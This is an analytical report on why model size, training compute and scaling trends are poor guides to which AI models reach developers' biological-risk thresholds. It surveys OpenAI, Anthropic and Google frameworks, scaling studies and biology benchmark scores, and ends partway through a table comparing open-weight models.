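# Model Size and Biological Risk: Why It Is Unclear Which AI Models Have Dangerous Capabilities

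## Biological-risk thresholds and measures of model size

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, and the leading ones have learned a great deal of biology. Scientists use them to plan experiments, interpret results and work out why a procedure failed. The same knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon, so the companies that build the most capable models test for this risk before release. Several have also published biological-risk thresholds, the levels of biological capability at which they require stronger safeguards.

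Developers tend to release models in families, with a large, expensive model and one or more smaller, cheaper ones. When the large model needs special safeguards, it is unclear whether the smaller ones do too. A developer that applies the safeguards to them by default may burden a harmless model. If it instead skips the safeguards because a model is small, it may release a dangerous one, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, since anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters. Anthropic ran the risk tests on Claude Sonnet 5 even though it is less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons.

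### Parameters and training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training the model predicts the next piece of a text over and over, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly each time to improve the prediction. The number of parameters is the usual meaning of a model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). They count the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rule of thumb connects the three quantities:

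training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

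Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens gives exactly the same figure. Two models can therefore match in training compute but differ tenfold in parameters, and a small model trained on enough text can use more compute than a large one. This makes it ambiguous to call one model "bigger" than another without specifying the measure.

Neither number reflects what the text was about. A trillion tokens of advertising add as much to the total as a trillion tokens of scientific papers. When a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, the formula counts the smaller model's own training but not the computation that went into the larger model. It also leaves out inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, for example on longer reasoning. The figures also mean something different for a biological AI model, a specialised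 system that learns mainly from data such as protein or DNA sequences, because its computation is applied to a much narrower subject.

### Uplift, latent capability and elicitation

Developers worry about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The same model can have different uplift depending on the baseline. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 30% could do it with today's search engines, and 40% could do it with a new model. The model's uplift is 30 percentage points against the older baseline and 10 against the newer one.

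*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats the choice of baseline for measuring a model's added risk as an open question. If the baseline moves, each new model can appear to add little danger while the absolute danger grows. A baseline fixed at a particular year avoids this problem but may become too rigid as the surrounding risks change.

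A test score can also understate what a model can do. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show in ordinary use or on a given test. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score the model could reach. Refusals are one source of this gap, since a model that declines to answer scores nothing on a question it could have answered. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse.

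In a review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought they were unlikely to have substantially underestimated capabilities. Uneven effort is a particular problem when comparing models from the same family. If testers work hard on the flagship but run only a quick check on the small model, part of the difference in scores will come from the difference in effort.

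### The developers' thresholds

The levels High and Critical come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's earlier levels were CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The Frontier Model Forum's brief records their wording as of May 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards.

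Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses "critical capability levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the level that covers biology is CBRN uplift level 1.

| Threshold | Who gains the ability | To do what | Stated baseline |
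|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or the model itself when connected to equipment | For the expert, develop a highly dangerous novel threat; for the model, complete the full production cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | None |
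| Anthropic CBRN-3 (earlier) | People or groups with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 (earlier) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Develop CBRN weapons with substantially greater capability | None |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
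| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No generative AI |

High, CBRN-3 and CB-1 all concern beginners and known weapons. The Frontier Model Forum found this idea, with slight variations, in the frameworks of six companies, and calls it the "non-expert uplift" threshold. Critical, CBRN-4 and CB-2 concern people who already have expertise or money, and these thresholds differ more from one another. A model could meet CBRN-4 by substantially speeding up an existing weapons process. To meet CB-2, a model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in a project that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19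 or worse. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but considerably fewer resources than a state.

Google has also changed its wording. In May 2025, its threshold referred to a substantial increase in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. In April 2026, it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Flynn and colleagues present this level as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

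OpenAI's text has been more stable. The High and Critical definitions reappear almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The definitions may still change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The old levels were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company rated Critical, for cybersecurity rather than biology.

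When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. At Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate protections. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Other models needed a stronger set of protections, ASL-3, which includes automated filters on the model's conversations and controls on who may bypass them. Anthropic now treats ASL-3 as the minimum at both weapons thresholds. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release of a model at its critical level.

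All these definitions require a model to give "meaningful", "significant" or "substantial" help, but no company attaches a number to the word. It is therefore unclear whether a model must enable most novices or only one in a hundred. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement here and that this makes companies hard to compare. The safeguard requirements are vague too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the misuse safeguards.

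### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Every entry in the table is a capability threshold, or close to one, because it describes something a model can do or help a person do. A developer or regulator could instead set a threshold by amount of harm or computation.

A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on acceptable harm, based on its likelihood and severity. Risk is the quantity people care about, but it is also the hardest to estimate. An estimate requires knowing how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed only with the model's help, and how many victims there would be. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while its governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Neither definition comes with a maximum acceptable probability,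 so neither is a full risk threshold. Google's phrase "additional expected harm" has the form of a risk threshold, because expected harm combines probability and severity, but Google does not publish a number for it.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, and it is by far the easiest of the three to apply. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, without any expertise in biology, and outsiders can check the calculation if the developer discloses the inputs. This is why some lawmakers use compute thresholds. However, compute is less closely connected to danger. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models above would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, regardless of what each had learned about biology.

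The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than compute. The brief also describes outcome-based thresholds, for which the developer writes an attack scenario and assesses how much the model would help someone carry it out. These connect a model's abilities to real harm more directly, but realistic scenarios are difficult to write and test. The preference for capability thresholds seems right to me in principle, but such thresholds depend entirely on how well the tests measure capabilities.

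The frameworks still use size and compute as signals that a model needs testing. In 2024 Anthropic set the interval between full assessments at a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, or six months of other improvements. An earlier version of the policy called for tests with a safety buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. The factors Google uses to decide whether an updated model needs a new assessment include its size, provenance and general benchmark scores, and Google may run the same check on models behind the frontier. The size of a smaller model in the same family can therefore affect whether Google tests it in full, but the threshold itself is still based on capability.

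### Why every estimate rests on proxies

No developer tests the dangerous ability from beginning to end. A complete test would require people without expertise to try to make and use a biological weapon with a model's help, which would be a crime and could cause the disaster the test is meant to prevent. The result would also depend on factors other than the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and dangerous materials.

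Testers therefore divide the problem into parts and measure stand-ins for each. A proxy benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that stands in for a dangerous ability nobody can test directly. Developers also ask specialists to probe the model for harmful help, and run trials in which novices attempt harmless work with and without the model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some recent examples. In one, OpenAI gave its model hypotheses from 21 unpublished experimental results and asked how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. In another, the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, but the laboratory was simulated and the organisms were benign.

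Such scores are only indirect evidence of real ability. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. If a novice using a model has an 80% chance at each step, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. A modest difference in proxy scores could therefore mean a threefold difference in the chance of finishing, or no difference if a novice cannot complete one of the untested steps. In practice, steps are not independent, and people can try again after a failure.

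OpenAI also holds that some proxy evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, to catch a model that might reach those levels before the next assessment. A low score for a small model is therefore reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to raise it.

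The final decision is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody yet knows which combination of results should settle it. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted that the CB-2 finding depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The most recent automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was run in May 2026 on an earlier model.

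## Scaling studies: what size predicts and what it does not

No test measures the dangerous ability from beginning to end, so it would help to predict it from something easier to measure, such as model size. Since about 2020, researchers have run scaling studies, in which they train or test models of many sizes and fit a curve through the results. These curves work very well for estimating how accurately a model predicts text, but much less reliably for estimating how well it does any particular task.

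### Why prediction loss falls smoothly

Prediction loss measures how far a model's predictions of the next token are from the actual text, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 25% gives 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens.

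Loss falls along a predictable curve as developers add parameters and text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula, in which L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text, which training cannot remove. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The introduction compared a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens to one with 70 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Both take the same compute to train, and the formula gives them almost the same loss, 1.96 for the smaller model and 1.93 for the larger. The constants come from one body of text and one family of model designs, so other models will not match these figures exactly.

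The curve is smooth because the loss averages an enormous number of predictions. A model learns grammar first, then common facts, then rare ones, and no single gain moves the average much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) describes the same effect with factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Scores at each level follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. The curves rise at different model sizes, so their average is close to a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count.

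This averaging also hides individual skills. Suppose one token in a million concerns a specialised technique, and loss on those tokens is 3 for a smaller model and 1 for a larger one. The typical probability of the correct token rises from about 5% to about 37%, but this lowers the overall loss by only 0.000002. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

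### How many facts a model can hold

Size does limit how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled collections of facts with a simple form, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and estimated how much of this information ended up in the parameters. They counted it in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even after the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that gives

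7 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bits = 14 × 10^9 bits = 1.75 × 10^9 bytes, or 1.75 gigabytes.

The model's 7 billion parameters take up 7 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Bojie Li calculates that picking out a founding year from 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits. With 14 billion bits, the model could hold roughly 1.5 billion such dates, ignoring the bits it needs for the institutions' names.

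The 2-bit figure holds when each fact appears about a thousand times during training. With a hundred appearances, it drops to about 1 bit. The mix of text matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could store considerably more knowledge when each document began with the name of its source website, because the model learned which sites were rich in facts. Architecture mattered less than one might expect, and a lightly updated version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, did as well as newer designs or better.

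Later work found a roughly similar capacity. Bojie Li cites a 2025 experiment by Morris and colleagues that found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, which would give the 7-billion-parameter model about 25 billion bits, or 3.15 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues separated what a model had memorised from what it had generalised, so the two experiments measured slightly different things. By either figure, a small model has plenty of room for a narrow technical subject. A thousand technical books with a megabyte of plain text each total one gigabyte, and much of that text is repetition.

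### Rare facts need repetition

A model with the capacity to learn a particular subject will not necessarily learn it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both an entity in a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. The relationship was causal, and it held across several question sets and for models with up to 176 billion parameters.

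Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. They had more success with retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant documents when it answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of later research, found that scaling had raised average performance but that failures on rare and specialised knowledge persisted.

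Bojie Li's study is the largest recent test of how model size relates to factual knowledge. It tested 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions, many of them about the founding years of obscure institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. The share of correct answers closely tracked the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). However, a single model's score gives only a rough estimate of its size. The 90% prediction interval spans about a factor of three in each direction, so a model that scores like a typical 30-billion-parameter model could have anywhere from about 10 billion to 90 billion parameters.

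Part of this close fit may come from how Li chose the questions. If a more capable reference model got a question wrong and a less capable one got it right, Li discarded the question as ambiguous. This removes bad questions, but also real cases in which a smaller model knew something a larger one did not. Those cases matter most here because a developer who has gathered thousands of documents on a subject could teach a small model facts that a much larger general model saw only once or twice. Leaving documents on a subject out of the training data would have the opposite effect, so that a model knew less about it than its size would predict.

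### The dispute over sudden abilities

Much of the early worry about scaling concerned skills more than facts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scores typically stay no better than guessing up to a certain scale, then rise steeply. The examples included multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. If dangerous abilities followed this pattern, a safe result for one model would be weak evidence that the next larger model is safe.

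In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring method created the apparent jumps in ability. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a model can improve for a long time while its score stays at zero. When the researchers used smoother measures, such as the probability of each correct token, many of the jumps became gradual curves.

The smoother measures also have problems. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) points out that answering a multiple-choice question requires telling the right option from the wrong ones. As models improve, they can assign a higher probability to the right option just because they have learned what answers look like, and the probabilities of the wrong options can rise for the same reason.

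Du and colleagues also objected to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on every option averages 0.75. The second score is twice as good, but both models get a quarter of the questions right and neither has learned anything about the answers. Such a measure can improve smoothly without any growth in ability.

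Other evidence points to some real jumps in ability. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks on which performance still jumps under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous metrics. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. This definition accounts better for a small model trained on a lot of text, which can reach the threshold before a larger, undertrained one.

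The two camps disagree less about practice than they seem to. Both accept that a pass-or-fail score can rise suddenly while underlying performance improves steadily. Whatever its cause, the jump matters to anyone who relies on a model to complete a task. Schaeffer's argument gives testers a way to anticipate it by measuring partial progress in models that still fail.

### A ten-step example

The ten-step project from the introduction also shows how steady progress can look abrupt. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability p^10.

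| Success at each step | Average failures in 100 steps | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 90% |

The increase in per-step success from 0.50 to 0.80 is the largest, but it raises overall success by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by 55. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about any measure of the form x^n, and adds that the effect is stronger when there are few points on the curve. A developer that releases a family of three models has only three points. If their per-step success rates are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, the largest model will seem to have acquired an ability that the smallest nearly lacks.

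Real steps are seldom independent. If one gap in knowledge causes all the failures, the steps succeed or fail together, and a model with a 0.90 chance of success per step completes the whole task 90% of the time instead of 35%. If a person notices each failure and can repeat the step once with the same chance of success, the chance per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and overall success rises from 35% to 90%. A single hard step lowers the chance of finishing, which is only 18% with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.20. The calculation explains the shape of the curve but cannot forecast success at a real project.

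### Better data and smaller models

Most of the curves above compare models trained in similar ways. Training methods have changed a great deal, and models can now do much more than older models of the same size.

To find out how much of this came from better text, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so the combined reduction was roughly 44-fold. The models were tiny and used about 60,000 times less compute than the 7-billion-parameter example. Patel and Han think that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models because they have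 room for poor text as well. If so, better data narrows the gap between small and large models.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), the work of a group at Tsinghua University, tracks the same progress by parameters. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density over time:

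ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open base models. Taken literally, that rate means a model needs a tenth as many parameters for the same score after about 11 months. Bojie Li's comparison implies a slower rate, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. The Tsinghua group says its measure is only relative and depends on the benchmarks used. Benchmarks can overstate newer models' abilities if the questions have leaked into their training text.

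The law failed when Bojie Li tested it on factual questions. It predicted that scores at a fixed model size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month, or about 46 points over three years. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to Li, this is because a reasoning method can be compressed into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began, has to be stored. Models of a given size are therefore improving at skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but the number of obscure facts a model holds still depends on its size. This limit matters less to someone who needs a model to know only one subject.

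Distillation is one way developers make small models denser. A large model (the teacher) generates training text for a small one (the student), and this text is cleaner than text from the open internet and spells out the reasoning. Kandpal's result suggests that distillation can also help with rare facts, because the teacher can restate a fact in hundreds of ways, often enough for the student to learn it. Distillation does not increase how much the student can store, and it passes on only what the teacher's outputs contain.

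As a result, strong performance soon becomes available on modest equipment. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance is also falling, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a different one. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the general rate at about 13-fold a year. Falling prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how small a capable model can be.

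### Total and active parameters

Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which gives them two sizes. Part of each model consists of blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The total parameters include every expert, and the active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token.

Training compute depends on the active parameters, because only they take part in the arithmetic. Knowledge follows total parameters more closely. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Bojie Li's study, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters explained 41%. Training a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 30 billion active ones takes about as much compute as training an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model on the same text. If the figure of 2 bits per parameter held for both models, the first could store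 250 gigabytes of facts and the second 7.5.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever produced good answers. This can make the model much more capable without increasing its number of parameters.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared pretraining loss with the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table takes these figures from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measured loss on its own text, so losses can be compared only within a company.

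| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but no maximum. Kaplan was arguing against a rival's proposal to limit models by their loss and had reason to pick striking examples. Epoch AI's own index supports the scores, with o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147.

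Training compute has become a weaker guide for similar reasons. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use inference compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does as much arithmetic as a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. The small model can use the extra tokens to check its work or try another approach, which makes each step more reliable. If it also has a search tool, it can look up facts it never stored.

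Models that reason at length before answering have improved much faster than others. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first such model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures, and reasoning models drove the change. The fourth measure, which showed no such speedup, allowed only five attempts and no tools. Two evaluations of the same small model can therefore give very different results depending on how long it may think and what it may look up.

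### The 2026 drop in pretraining loss

Progress in pretraining has recently sped up again. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that they are the key to understanding AI progress, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 OpenAI models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

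The cause of the drop is still unclear. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the drop may show delayed research and a larger training budget taking effect together. *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts this. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

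The broad capability indexes show no matching break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. If so, benchmark scores could rise while loss barely changes, as happened up to 2025, and loss could improve suddenly without an equally sudden rise in scores. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, so even a reliable trend would be only indirect evidence of what its models know about biology.

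## Biology benchmarks across models of different sizes

Biology benchmarks measure what a model knows about biology more directly than loss does. Most consist of exam-style questions that testers can give to any model and grade in the same way, so most published comparisons of small and large models rely on them. The questions range from textbook facts to problems that a virologist might take to a more experienced colleague.

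### What the benchmarks ask

The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that someone could misuse. Its creators left out anything they thought too sensitive to publish. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers ordinary research tasks such as finding a result in the literature, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. For one part, ProtocolQA, the question writers took published laboratory protocols, changed or removed a step, and described the failed result. The model has to work out how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so the model must answer in its own words.

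OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also covers two tests that the company built from unpublished material. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used and made up three questions about each, based on realistic mistakes. The tacit-knowledge set, which OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down.

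The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image. The questions cover standard laboratory methods, some of which could be misused, but no overtly hazardous material. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% on average.

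SecureBio has also built three text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers general laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts find especially worrying. World-Class Biology asks for free-form answers that require rare expert knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the open-weight model developer Reflection AI published in November 2026, gives expert reference scores of 33% for the MBCT, 31% for the HPCT and 14% for World-Class Biology.

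Scores on VCT are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. With six statements there are 2^6 = 64 possible answers, so a random guess is right 1.6% of the time. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability p^6:

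0.78^6 ≈ 23%

0.90^6 ≈ 53%

The first figure is close to the virologists' average and the second to the best model's score on the full test in mid-2026. On these assumptions, a model that judges 90% of statements correctly scores more than twice as high as experts who judge 78% correctly. As in the ten-step project, small differences in accuracy on single statements lead to large differences in the score.

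### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, with ten runs of each. Over that period the best score on VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or passed experts on WMDP-Bio, on LAB-Bench's cloning problems, and on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Prompting a model to reason step by step made little difference, but the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually helped.

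Scores levelled off well below 100% on three benchmarks: WMDP-Bio, PubMedQA (which draws on medical research papers), and the biology part of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Justen suspected that models had reached the limit of what these benchmarks could measure, and that some of the questions or answers were wrong.

On the full VCT, with images, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 53.5% in July. In OpenAI's own run, on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, Sol scored 55.5%.

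The table compares the best GPT-5.6 result on each test with a human reference score. For SecureBio's four tests, the best result is the higher of the scores from the ordinary Sol model and a version without refusals.

| Test | Human reference | Basis of the reference | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Average virologist, own speciality | 53.5% |
| MBCT | 33% | Just above the median expert | 60.0% |
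| HPCT | 31% | Just above the median expert | 68.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | Just above the average PhD biologist | 68.3% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 43.5% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.0% |
| Tacit-knowledge set | 80% | Experts' most common answer to each question | 84.1% |

ProtocolQA is the only test in the table on which the experts still outscore the models. The last score is Terra's, a cheaper model than Sol, and it counts refusals as correct answers.

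### Models of stated size

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models whose parameter counts are public. Meta wanted to know whether releasing its Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters, would add to the risk from models already available. Meta gave all four models the same generous limit on answer length. BioLP-Bench, in the last column, tests whether a model can find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes.

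| Model | Parameters (billions) | WMDP-Bio | VCT, text only | MBCT | HPCT | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 32 | 78.1% | 23.8% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 17.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 86.3% | 40.7% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 25.0% |
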